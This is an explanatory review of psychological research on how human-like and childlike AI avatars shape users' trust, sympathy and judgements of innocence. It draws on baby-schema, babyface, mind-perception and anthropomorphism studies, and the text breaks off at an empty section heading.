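# Human-like and childlike avatars for AI systems: effects on trust, sympathy and perceived intentions

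## What AI avatars are and why their appearance might matter

An AI avatar is the still or animated figure that represents an AI system on a screen or in a device. It can be a realistic human face, a cartoon child or a soft, toy-like creature. Meta's Muse is a recent AI product with such a figure. Psychologists have studied for decades how faces affect the way people treat one another. An avatar's appearance might similarly affect how much people trust an AI system, how protective they feel towards it and whether they think it could harm them.

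The avatar is separate from the system behind it. In most current products, a large language model composes the replies, and other software draws the face and moves its lips. A large language model is a program that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. A company could use one model behind both a grey-haired doctor and a six-year-old girl, and the model would have the same medical knowledge in both cases. The company will often also instruct the model to talk in character, so the girl may use shorter words than the doctor. This changes the style of the replies but leaves the model's abilities more or less the same.

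People can't freely choose how old they look. Somebody who looks five almost certainly is five, and has the strength and cunning of a five-year-old. An avatar's apparent age carries no such information. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, note that designers control an avatar's appearance entirely. In *All Too Human?* (2024), Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a related distinction between some human-sounding habits, which a language model picks up from its training text without anyone planning them, and features that somebody chose, such as a name, a voice or a body.

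### Human-likeness and childlikeness

Human-likeness is how closely a figure resembles a human being in looks, voice or manner. Anthropomorphism is when an observer attributes feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human. Much of the research on robots uses one word for both, and Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that this has muddled the findings. They give the example of an imaginary robot that has two eye-like orbs at the front of its head and backs away when a person approaches. One observer may think the robot is frightened, and another may think it is politely making room. An engineer may know that the orbs play no part in the robot's vision, and attribute nothing to it. The design is the same in all three cases. So researchers who swap one face for another in an experiment are measuring the effect of a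 design. They learn about anthropomorphism only if they also ask participants what they believed the robot was thinking or feeling.

Childlikeness is separate from human-likeness. A photorealistic woman of fifty is very human-like but not childlike, a plush creature with huge eyes is childlike but not human-like, and a realistic animated toddler is both. If researchers compare a cute cartoon with a realistic adult, they change both properties at once and can't tell which one made the difference.

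The usual account of what makes a figure childlike goes back to the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who in 1943 described a *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. His list of features was:

- a head that is large for the body
- a high, bulging forehead
- large eyes, set below the middle of the head
- round, full cheeks
- short, thick limbs
- a soft, springy body surface
- clumsy movements

Researchers who study only faces have since added a short nose and a small chin. Lorenz thought that the features worked as an innate trigger, so that a person who sees them feels tenderness and wants to give care without first concluding that they are looking at a baby. That would explain why puppies and dolls have the same effect, and why a drawing on a phone might too.

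The features are not the only source of cuteness. Ohashi and Nittono (2026), in *Beyond the baby schema*, showed photographs to 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States. Each photograph contained either a stuffed animal or a plain cylindrical pillow, and a person was either holding it or not. When the researchers pooled the two countries, people rated objects in somebody's hands as slightly cuter, so context counts for something. But the difference between animals and pillows was far larger. (The comparison is a generous one for the baby schema, since a stuffed panda also has a face and a pillow has none.)

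Two further terms describe how people might respond to a childlike figure. Caretaking tendency is the wish, stated or shown, to look after, help or protect something. Perceived innocence is the belief that an agent does not intend harm or would not do it. They often go together, but an adult who takes scissors away from a toddler may want to protect the child without fully believing that the child would do no harm.

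How strongly a feature affects judgement is a matter of degree, and most of the studies in this field report it as an effect size called *d*: the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average.) Zhang and Liu provide an easy example from Chinese names, where a doubled syllable sounds childish. About half of their 205 students read about a railway worker called Liu Guoguo and the rest about one called Liu Guo. They rated the person they imagined from 1, most baby-like, to 7, most adult-like. The averages were 4.22 and 5.61, and the standard deviation in each group was close to 1.4, so

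*d* = (5.61 − 4.22) / 1.38 ≈ 1.01.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a *d* of 1, the two groups' answers overlap a lot. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who read the doubled name will have imagined a more childlike person than a randomly chosen student from the other group about three times in four.

### Trust, reliance and first impressions

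Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to a system, and reliance is acting on what the system says or does. A person can have either without the other. An office worker may rely all day on a scheduling assistant she distrusts, because her employer offers no other, while someone who says he trusts his chatbot completely may never have asked it anything important. Questionnaires mostly measure trust rather than reliance, which is the source of most accidents.

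Trust also has more than one source. Psychologists commonly sort first impressions along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-meaning someone seems, which Zhang and Liu summarize as including friendliness and harmlessness. Competence is how able someone seems. A person choosing a surgeon wants both but might settle for competence, while a person choosing someone to sit with a sick relative might put warmth first.

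### Why people see minds in things

The most cited general theory of anthropomorphism is from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. People anthropomorphise a great deal, but not always and not equally, and they explain this variation by three factors.

Elicited agent knowledge is the knowledge that comes to mind when a person tries to make sense of something. People know more about human beings than about any other kind of agent, so knowledge about humans comes to mind first, and more readily when the thing looks or behaves like a human. The theory therefore predicts that users will attribute more thoughts and feelings to an AI system when its avatar has a more human-like face. The theory is not about age, but it could plausibly be extended to childlike avatars. A childlike face should bring to mind what people know about children, including that they mean no harm and can't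 do very much.

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what is going on. It leads people to explain a thing's behavior in human terms when they can't otherwise explain it. Few users know why a language model gives one answer rather than another. On this theory, an avatar should therefore have the most effect on people who understand the system least, and the effect should shrink as the system becomes more predictable to them.

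The last factor, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. Lonely people should therefore anthropomorphise more. Akbulut and colleagues cite a supporting experiment, in which people whom researchers had made more conscious of their loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. The same avatar may thus affect lonely and contented users quite differently.

The two motives may lead people to see different kinds of mind. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) reports experiments in which people who wanted to predict what a group would do attended more to its capacity to plan and intend, while people who wanted to get on with the group attended more to its capacity to feel. If this carries over to AI, a user looking for company will attribute feelings to a childlike avatar, and a user worried about what the system might do next will attribute plans to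 it. The experiments were about human groups, though (one concerned Americans' views of Iran), so applying their results to AI is a guess.

### Social responses to computers

A rival tradition puts much less weight on what people believe. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford reported an experiment on whether people are polite to computers. Students worked with a computer that taught them facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated its teaching on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, 5.6 on average against 4.5, much as people go easier on a colleague who asks them directly how a presentation went.

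Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in *The Media Equation*, from a series of studies like this one, that people treat media as they treat real life. They included experts in this claim and wrote that "thinking will not make it go away". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and gender stereotypes to computers. They described these responses as mindless, meaning that people follow a social habit without asking whether it makes sense. Researchers call this approach Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA.

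According to CASA, telling users "this is only a program" should do little good, because their social response never depended on believing it was anything more. The computer in the 1994 experiment had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I", yet people were polite to it. So a face is not necessary for a social response, and an avatar could at most strengthen one that a text-only chatbot already gets. Akbulut and colleagues describe later work in which people adjust how socially they behave to the number and kind of human cues a machine presents, which leaves more room for design to matter.

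Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, compared with about 20 in the original comparison, and did not find the effect. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7 (*d* = −0.03). The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), so the result is strong evidence against the large effect reported in 1994 but weaker evidence against a small one. Heyselaar notes a possible flaw, which is that people today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Her own explanation is that people respond socially to new technology, and that these responses fade as it becomes ordinary. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 43 to 51 still show the effect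 but those aged 18 to 29 no longer do. This fits the idea that the response depends on which machines people grew up with better than the idea that everybody has the same fixed response.

None of this settles the question for present-day AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should hold for chatbots because they are still new and give far richer social cues than desktop computers did, but this is an expectation rather than a finding. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the classic experiments mostly involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, whereas a modern chatbot can remember its user and adapt. Social responses to AI also show signs of fading. According to research summarised in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), people become less polite to AI during a conversation, and do so faster than they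 do with other humans, yet they still judge polite systems more trustworthy. A cautious prediction for avatars is that their appearance matters most at first meeting, and that a ten-minute experiment will overstate its effect on someone who has used the product for a year.

### Agency and experience

If people see a mind behind an avatar, the next question is what kind of mind they see. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a dog, God, and a robot head called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

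Among the 18 capacities, the researchers found two groups whose members rose and fell together from one character to the next. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. *Agency* is the capacity to act and plan, and includes self-control, memory and telling right from wrong. Adults scored high on both, the baby had experience but almost no agency, and God and the robot had agency but little experience.

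The researchers compared the dimensions with people's personal judgements using the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that two measurements rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. When people judged which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated with agency at *r* = 0.82 and with experience at only 0.22. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measurement that is associated with the other, here about 67% and 5%. When people judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated with experience at 0.85 and with agency at only 0.26. Correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 are very high for psychology, partly because each compares 13 averages, and averaging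 cancels out differences between individual respondents. They don't show that one judgement causes the other.

So people are more likely to blame something they think has agency and to protect something they think can feel. A childlike avatar on an AI system creates conflicting expectations, since people should see a machine as having agency but not feeling, and a child as the reverse. Gray and colleagues included Kismet, a robot with large eyes and mobile ears, in their survey and told respondents that it communicated by facial expressions and "vocal babbles". Respondents still judged it as they would a machine. Kismet is only one robot, and respondents knew it from a photograph and a short description, but the result suggests that big eyes alone won't make people see a machine quite as they see a baby.

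Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it was premature to conclude from the map that people divide mental life into just two parts. They suggest that its two dimensions may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how they think about the mind. This criticism matters little for avatars, because a user has to tell one sort of being from another when a language model appears as a little girl.

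### Moral typecasting

Two years later, two of the same researchers proposed in *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) that people sort those involved in a moral event into agents, who do good or harm, and patients, who receive it, and then find it hard to see anyone as both. On this view, someone who seems able to suffer will seem less able to do wrong. In their first study, 69 people looked at pictures of Sam and Roger, each either 5 or 25 years old, and read that Sam had pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard had cut Roger's leg. People held the five-year-old Sam less responsible than the adult Sam and thought his action was less intentional. They also thought the five-year-old Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger.

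The result about responsibility is solid. Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with an adult and a baby in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large project to re-run well-known experiments. They found a *d* of 0.95, compared with 0.80 in Gray and Wegner's original. On its own, the result is also unsurprising, since small children really are less responsible for what they do. The theory becomes interesting only if people make the same judgement about something that merely looks like a child.

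There is an apparent contradiction with the earlier work, which had treated agency and experience as separate dimensions that can vary freely. If they are independent, how can more of one mean less of the other? Gray and Wegner's answer is to rotate the map by 45 degrees. Write *A* for a character's agency score and *E* for its experience score. The same information then fits into two new numbers:

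*M* = (*A* + *E*) / √2 and *P* = (*E* − *A*) / √2.

*M* measures how much mind a character seems to have overall. Typecasting is a claim about *P*, which measures whether the character is more of a patient or more of an agent. A baby and a robot can have a similar *M* and opposite values of *P*.

The theory predicts that users will see a childlike avatar as innocent. If they feel that the figure could be hurt, they should find it harder to imagine the system hurting them, and should blame it less if it does. Gray and Wegner add that a patient makes those around it seem more like agents. If that holds for products, people might direct their anger over a childlike assistant's mistake at the company or at the user who gave the instruction.

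*The Agency of Harmful Agents* presents evidence against part of typecasting theory. The theory requires people to attribute extra agency to those who do harm, but the studies indicate that people attribute less agency to them. Because this finding is about wrongdoers, it doesn't refute the prediction that avatars that look vulnerable will also seem harmless. It does reduce confidence in that prediction, which comes from the same theory.

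### Babyfaces and the uncanny valley

Babyface overgeneralisation is a simpler account that leads to much the same prediction. It means judging an adult or an object with infant-like features as if it had an infant's character. The usual explanation is that ignoring a real infant does more harm than fussing over a round-faced adult, so people respond too readily to infant-like features. In the research that Zhang and Liu review, people see babyfaced adults as friendlier, more trustworthy and less threatening, but also as less competent and physically weaker. Unlike typecasting, this account doesn't assume that the observer sees a mind capable of suffering. It requires only the shape of the face, so it can apply to a cartoon.

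The uncanny valley concerns human-likeness, not childlikeness. In a 1970 essay, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that as robots become more human-like, people warm to them until the resemblance is almost complete, when affection drops sharply into unease. Affection recovers only when the likeness is perfect. He thought movement would deepen the drop, and he advised designers to stop at the first peak in affection rather than aim for full realism. Mori based the curve on intuition rather than measurements, so it is best treated as a hypothesis, and researchers have since tested it with mixed success. It predicts that people will feel uneasy about avatars with almost realistic faces but not about those with cartoon faces.

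### Where the predictions conflict

Put side by side, these theories don't add up to one forecast. The plainest conflict is over trust in a childlike avatar. Overgeneralisation predicts that it gains warmth and loses competence, and trust draws on both. As a rough sum, the change in trust is

Δ*T* = *a*Δ*W* + *b*Δ*C*,

where *W* is warmth, *C* is competence, and *a* and *b* are the weights that a user gives them in a particular task. Take some invented numbers, and let a childlike face raise warmth by 0.6 standard deviations and lower competence by 0.4. For a companion app, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, trust goes up by 0.40. For a medical adviser, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it goes down by 0.10. The same drawing has helped one product and damaged the other, and two careful experiments could reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

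According to the three-factor theory, a more realistic face leads people to draw more on their knowledge of humans. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people are put off by a face that is almost realistic. These claims are compatible, since a user could attribute a rich mind to a nearly perfect face and still dislike it. With a realistic child avatar, the baby schema should attract people while the near-realism repels them, and enlarging the eyes to make the avatar cuter also makes it look less like a real human. A cartoon child avoids this problem, which may be one reason for designers to prefer it.

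The theories also disagree about accountability. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, argue that seeing an agent as human-like affects whether people hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral care. If both rise with human-likeness, a more human avatar should attract more blame and more sympathy. Under typecasting, more of one means less of the other, so a childlike avatar should attract sympathy and avoid blame.

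Users can trust an assistant's intentions without trusting its competence. A user may doubt that a childlike assistant can add up a tax return and still feel sure that it would never do anything behind her back. She would follow its advice less often, but might readily leave it switched on in the bedroom or give it the password to her email.

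## Studies of human faces that look childlike

Most claims about childlike avatars are based on research on human faces, which is older and much larger than the research on avatars. The research on faces includes studies of babies and of adults with babyish faces.

### Infants and the wish to give care

Lorenz drew up his list of features by eye and, according to *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, measured nothing systematically. Later researchers tested the list with line drawings, or compared photographs of different babies, who also differed in hair, eye colour and much else. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) avoided both problems by altering photographs of the same babies. They measured the faces of 40 babies aged 7 to 13 months. For 17 of these babies, they made one version with a rounder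 face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and another version with the opposite changes. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so each picture still looked like a normal baby. The changes were subtle, since a face one standard deviation wider than average was only 14 pixels wider in a picture where the head was 500 pixels tall.

American students looked at all 51 pictures, including the unaltered ones, for four seconds each. In the final sample, 62 students rated how cute each baby was and another 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it, both on scales from 1 to 5. Both ratings rose with the baby schema. The published *t* statistics give a rough size for the effect on caretaking. When the same people rate two sets of pictures, *t* divided by the square root of the number of people is the average change, measured in standard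 deviations of the change. Between the least and most babyish versions this comes to

women: 6.8 / √25 ≈ 1.4, and men: 4.8 / √19 ≈ 1.1.

Both are large, although comparing people with themselves often produces bigger numbers than comparing two separate groups. The students also only clicked on a number and did not look after a baby. The researchers had told them that each baby would appear in several versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences.

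That experiment used only pictures of real babies, so it doesn't show whether the same proportions have the same effect on anything else. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, applied the same procedure to human adults, dogs and cats as well as babies. Fifty British children aged three to six saw the two versions of each face side by side while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and another 32 rated the pictures one at a time. The children's gaze favoured the more infantile versions, and they found them cuter, even when the face was an animal's. *Isn't It Cute* tested cars, enlarging their headlights among other changes. It recorded 57 participants' ratings and facial muscle activity, and they responded more warmly to the babyfaced cars. People don't mistake cars for infants, so at least the feeling of cuteness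 seems to depend on the shape.

There is less evidence about how people act. In *Do Babyfaced Adults Receive More Help?*, Keating, Randall and colleagues looked for a difference in helping in both a western and a non-western culture. According to Glocker and colleagues' summary, adults received more help when the researchers had enlarged their eyes and lips.

*Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) used the same baby pictures in a brain-imaging study of 16 childless women aged 20 to 28. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, was higher for the most babyish faces than for the unaltered or least babyish ones, but did not differ significantly between those two. The researchers take this to be how a baby's looks promote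 care. That goes beyond the data, because the wider structure that contains the nucleus accumbens is also active when people cooperate or give to charity, and the women were rating cuteness, not deciding whether to help anybody.

### Parents and non-parents, women and men

There is little evidence that parents respond more strongly to childlike faces than people without children do. The students in the rating experiment were 19 on average and the women in the scanner had no children, so neither study compared the two groups. According to the research reviewed in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, baby schema increases the motivation to give care in both parents and childless adults. Imaging studies of mothers have mostly looked at their response to their own child. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions* describes one in which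 reward regions were more active when mothers saw their own baby smiling than when they saw an unfamiliar baby smiling. This is evidence of attachment to a particular child, and doesn't suggest that parents respond more strongly than other adults to an unfamiliar baby.

Children's facial proportions can affect how parents judge them. Zebrowitz, Kendall-Tackett and Fafel (1991), in *The influence of children's facial maturity on parental expectations and punishment*, examined the perception that mature-faced children are better at following complicated instructions, more likely to know right from wrong, shrewder and stronger. If people who live with children still hold this perception, experience with real children probably does little to correct it.

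The evidence on sex differences is somewhat better. In the rating experiment by Glocker and colleagues, women and men found the babies equally cute but differed in how much they wanted to care for them. Women wanted to care for the most babyish versions more than the unaltered ones (*t* = 4.7), but men did not (*t* = 0.8). Men did respond to the baby schema, since they wanted to care for the least babyish versions less. With 25 women and 19 men, the difference between the sexes was only just statistically significant. Earlier studies were inconsistent, but those that found a difference usually found that women responded more.

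### Babyfaced defendants

Babyfaced adults raise a different question, because observers know they are looking at an adult. The claim most relevant to perceived innocence is that people think babyfaced adults are both more honest and more naive than other adults. In court, seeming honest makes a defendant less likely to be suspected of deliberate cheating, but seeming naive makes negligence, such as forgetting to repair stairs, more plausible.

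In *What's in a Face?*, Berry and Zebrowitz-McArthur (1988) used a simulated trial to test whether a babyish face would still influence people who had other meaningful information about the defendant. Earlier experiments had mostly given participants only a face. In the trial, participants still convicted babyfaced defendants less often of intentional crimes and more often of negligent ones. When they knew a defendant was guilty of negligence, they recommended a lighter punishment if the defendant was babyfaced.

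Zebrowitz and McDonald (1991), in *Impact of Litigants' Baby-facedness and Attractiveness on Adjudications in Small Claims Courts*, then studied 506 real cases. The more babyfaced defendants were, the more often they won when accused of intentional wrongdoing. They won less often in negligence cases, as predicted, but this result was not statistically significant. Later papers sometimes cite it as if it were. Defendants with more mature faces also had to pay larger sums to babyfaced plaintiffs. In *Courts are often kinder to baby-faced people* (Deseret News, 1998), Zebrowitz attributed the main finding to people seeing the babyfaced as naive and honest, and so as less likely to do wrong on purpose.

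These effects did not depend on the litigants' attractiveness or age, or on the legal features of the case that the researchers recorded. But because faces were not randomly assigned to defendants, the results could reflect differences in how babyfaced defendants behaved in court or how often they were innocent. The simulated trial avoids this problem, and the real cases had consequences that the simulation lacked, so the two studies together make the finding on intentional wrongs more convincing than either would alone.

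A related finding makes it less likely that courts are simply reading character correctly. *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* reports that among 742 convicted murderers in Florida, those whose faces people found less trustworthy were more likely to have received a death sentence than a life sentence. The researchers found the same link among people whom the courts had later exonerated. (They studied trustworthy-looking faces in general, which are not the same thing as babyfaces.)

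### Babyfaced executives

The most detailed experiments are about business. Gorn, Jiang and Johar (2008), in *Babyfaces, Trait Inferences, and Company Evaluations in a Public Relations Crisis*, gave students in Hong Kong a made-up news story about a drug company whose cold remedy caused headaches. In the story, the chief executive denied having known this. The photographs of him all showed the same man, edited with software to have either larger eyes and a smaller chin or smaller eyes and a larger chin. In a pilot study, 89 students found the babyfaced version kinder, warmer and more honest, but did not find it younger, less expert or more attractive.

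In the first experiment, 134 students read that 1%, 10% or 20% of users had headaches, and then rated the company from 1 to 7. In the second, 194 students also had to keep either a seven-digit number or a single digit in mind while they read. In the third, 111 students first memorised photographs of six supposed criminals with their offences. For half of the students, the babyfaced criminals had committed the less intentional offences, which fits the stereotype, and for the other half the pairing was reversed.

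| Situation | Company's rating, babyfaced executive | Company's rating, mature-faced executive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users affected | 3.56 | 2.92 |
| 10% affected | 3.43 | 2.96 |
| 20% affected | 2.70 | 3.12 |
| 20% affected, remembering one digit | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| 20% affected, remembering seven digits | 3.76 | 2.96 |
| 1% affected, after the usual pairing | 3.54 | 3.07 |
| 1% affected, after the opposite pairing | 2.72 | 3.28 |

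In the mildest crisis, the babyface helped by a medium amount (*d* ≈ 0.6), and ratings of the executive's honesty differed by about as much. Even with the babyface, his average honesty rating was 3.55, below the middle of the scale, so the students still tended to disbelieve him, though less strongly.

The advantage of a childlike face disappeared when students were told that a fifth of users had headaches, presumably because they concluded that he must have known about the problem. It returned when students had to remember seven digits at the same time. Most of these distracted students could still recall the percentage afterwards, so they had noticed it but not used it in their judgments. Gorn and colleagues conclude that the impression of honesty comes automatically and that correcting it takes effort. This explanation needs more evidence, because each combination of conditions had only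 about two dozen students and the ratings of honesty showed the full pattern less clearly than the ratings of the company.

In the third experiment, students spent five minutes memorising babyfaced villains, and this reversed the effect, even though the executive's face was not among those they had studied. Other researchers had earlier tried to reverse the stereotype and mostly failed. If the later result holds up, a few well-chosen counterexamples can change how people respond to babyfaces, at least for an hour in a laboratory.

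### What a babyface costs

The last experiment in the series showed that a babyish face can also be a disadvantage. The company had to replace its chief executive, and 98 students rated how good a choice the successor was on a scale from 1 to 8. They preferred a babyfaced successor when the previous chief executive had been accused of lying (4.87 against 4.21). When he had been too trusting of his own scientists, they preferred a mature-faced successor (4.40 against 3.83), whom they expected to be more watchful.

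Gorn and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which people rated babyfaced applicants higher for jobs that seemed to need warmth and submissiveness, and mature-faced applicants higher for jobs that seemed to need dominance or shrewdness. In the research that Zhang and Liu review, people also see babyfaced adults as less suited to leadership and less competent in politics. Patients are more satisfied with babyfaced doctors, but in malpractice cases people are more likely to think that a babyfaced doctor has been deceptive. This seems to conflict with the courtroom studies. Perhaps people feel more betrayed by someone who had seemed innocent.

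A babyface mainly makes people seem weak, yielding and unguarded, rather than less competent in every respect. In *Facial appearance and impressions of 'credibility'*, Masip, Garrido and Herrero (2004) showed 324 Spanish students one photograph each of the same man. He appeared as a child, an adult or an older man, in a babyfaced, intermediate or mature-faced version. The shape of the face accounted for 9% of the variation in how dominant he seemed, 8% for strength, 6% for shrewdness and 4% for warmth. It accounted for only 2% for honesty, the trait that much of this research emphasises, though this result comes from one man's face. Face shape had no significant effect on how intelligent he seemed, and the business students likewise thought the babyfaced executive no less intelligent or knowledgeable.

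The same experiment tested the effects of a babyish face and of age separately. Students thought the babyfaced versions were less inclined to say untrue things, but they thought the child was more inclined to do so than the adult or the older man. The exception was false accusations of sexual abuse, which they considered least likely from the child. All these effects were small, but they suggest that people believe children make things up, and that they see a child's innocence in a babyfaced adult without expecting the same untruthfulness. An avatar that depicts an actual child might seem more inclined to say untrue things.

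### Whether babyfaced people are more honest or gentle

Observers largely agree on who looks honest, but few researchers have tested whether they are right. *Is There A Kernel Of Truth In Judgements Of Deceptiveness?* (Masip and Garrido, 2001) reviews the attempts. The most encouraging one, from 1990, found that strangers' ratings of honesty from a photograph matched the opinions of classmates who had known the person for five or nine weeks. Bond, Berry and Omar objected in 1994 that classmates also see the face and may share the strangers' prejudice. To test whether an impression is accurate, researchers need to know whether the person lies when given the chance.

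Bond and colleagues invited 133 students to help with six experiments that involved deceiving someone, and to write a deceptive letter. Students who looked honest to strangers volunteered for fewer deceptions. This is some evidence that first impressions of honesty are partly accurate, but babyish features such as a round face and big eyes did not explain the link.

Masip and Garrido repeated the study with 85 Spanish students and found no relation between looking honest and being willing to deceive. Babyfacedness was unrelated to both. Their measure did little to distinguish between students, since most agreed to most of the deceptions and saw little wrong with lying for science. Nearly all the participants were women. The study can't rule out a weak relation.

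If anything, the evidence suggests that babyfaced young people are less gentle than their peers. Masip and Garrido cite research in which babyfaced young delinquents had more criminal charges than mature-faced ones, and babyfaced middle-class boys showed more bad behaviour, including lying. Babyfaced boys also did better at school than their peers, contrary to the idea that they are intellectually weak. One explanation for both results is that boys tired of seeming childish try to prove otherwise. Bond and colleagues had considered another explanation for the lying, which is that someone who looks honest rarely arouses suspicion, so their lies succeed and they learn to tell more.

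Even if better studies found that babyfaced people are slightly more honest, it wouldn't follow that an AI system with a childlike avatar is more honest. The possible causes of such a link in humans all involve a person's biology or experience. The same biology might shape both face and temperament, or years of being trusted might make someone trustworthy. A designer chooses an avatar's face, so these causes don't connect it to the system's honesty.

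The point is easier to see in terms of odds. When an observer learns that someone is babyfaced, the odds that the person is honest should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(babyface | honest) / *P*(babyface | dishonest).

The two probabilities are the shares of honest and of dishonest people who have a babyface. If these were 55% and 45%, to use invented numbers, the ratio would be about 1.22, and an observer who was 80% sure of someone's honesty should become 83% sure after seeing a babyface. For an avatar, the corresponding shares depend on what companies choose. If companies with safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to pick a childlike figure, the ratio is 1, and an observer who was 80% sure that a system is safe should stay 80% sure. If companies with unsafe systems are more likely to pick one, the ratio is below 1, and the observer should become less sure.

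A childlike figure could still be informative indirectly, for instance if companies used such figures only on products they had tested for use by children. But then the evidence would be the companies' testing policy, and research on human faces would be irrelevant to it.

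## Experiments on human-like appearance and trust

Researchers can randomly assign participants to use a machine with a human name, voice or face, or the same machine with a plain screen. Only the presentation differs, so any difference in trust should come from it. Researchers have run such experiments for decades, but most gave the machine a name, a voice or a friendlier writing style. Fewer changed the face, so there is less evidence about faces than about these other cues.

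### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. An experimenter read nearly the same script as Iris's to the second group. Participants rated the car after about six minutes. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had designed to be unavoidable.

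People thought Iris was better at sensing, anticipating and planning than the plain self-driving car (*d* = 0.65), and they trusted her more on an overall score (*d* = 0.48). But that score combines questionnaire answers with reactions to the crash, and the two self-driving groups did not differ significantly in trust on the questionnaire. The difference came from the crash reactions, which the researchers measured by combining each driver's change in heart rate with students' ratings of how startled the driver looked on video. The Iris group was calmer (*d* = 0.68). Calm is an indirect sign of trust, since a pleasant voice could soothe a passenger without making her more willing to let the car take her children to school. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the research was done through a grant with General Motors, which wanted to know whether people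 would trust such cars.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about accountability. One theory predicts more blame for a human-like machine, and another predicts less blame for a machine that seems vulnerable. People blamed Iris, and the company and engineers behind her, less than they blamed the plain self-driving car and its makers (*d* = 0.44), but Iris didn't seem vulnerable. The other driver had clearly caused the crash, and Waytz and colleagues reason that a driver who seems competent gets less blame for somebody else's mistake. They did not test a crash that Iris had caused.

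### Trust after a machine makes mistakes

In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect they call trust resilience. The difference was larger when people were more uncertain. It largely disappeared when the advisers behaved as people do when trying to regain trust, so a plain computer may get much of the same benefit by behaving this way.

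A common explanation is that people expect humans to make occasional mistakes but expect machines to be right every time, so they lose more trust in a machine with each mistake. Resilient trust is useful when an error is a fluke, but in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so anyone who kept trusting it was making a mistake.

Later evidence for trust resilience is weak. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, heard a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust in it and then made a final choice. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 0%. The decline in trust differed between advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

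A small brain-imaging experiment, *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, found evidence against the idea that a human appearance protects a system from the consequences of its errors. In the second half of the session, people used bad advice less when it came from a human than when it came from a machine. Only about two dozen people received advice, so this result is no firmer than the one it contradicts, but the idea now needs better support than it has.

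### What the meta-analyses found

*Talking body* summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into an average. Earlier researchers often relied on both. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants, and found that human-likeness had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded, including how much they felt they trusted the robot. The other covered robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, with 108 samples and about 11,000 people, and also found that human-likeness had a positive effect on trust.

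The effects behind these averages vary widely. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, found that human-likeness, including a human-like appearance, had stronger effects when the machine served the person than when the two worked together. Appearance and voice also had stronger effects in studies where people interacted with the machine remotely rather than in the same room. A phone assistant serves its user remotely, so these results suggest that avatars should matter most in this kind of product.

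*Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of computer characters that build a relationship with the user, describes an experiment by Gong with four levels of human-likeness, from robot-like characters to real human faces. Students rated the more human-like characters as more competent and trustworthy. The review also reports that other studies found no effect. Some did not control for the characters' attractiveness, and others compared a character with plain text, which changes the medium as well as the human-likeness.

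### A live chatbot in ten countries

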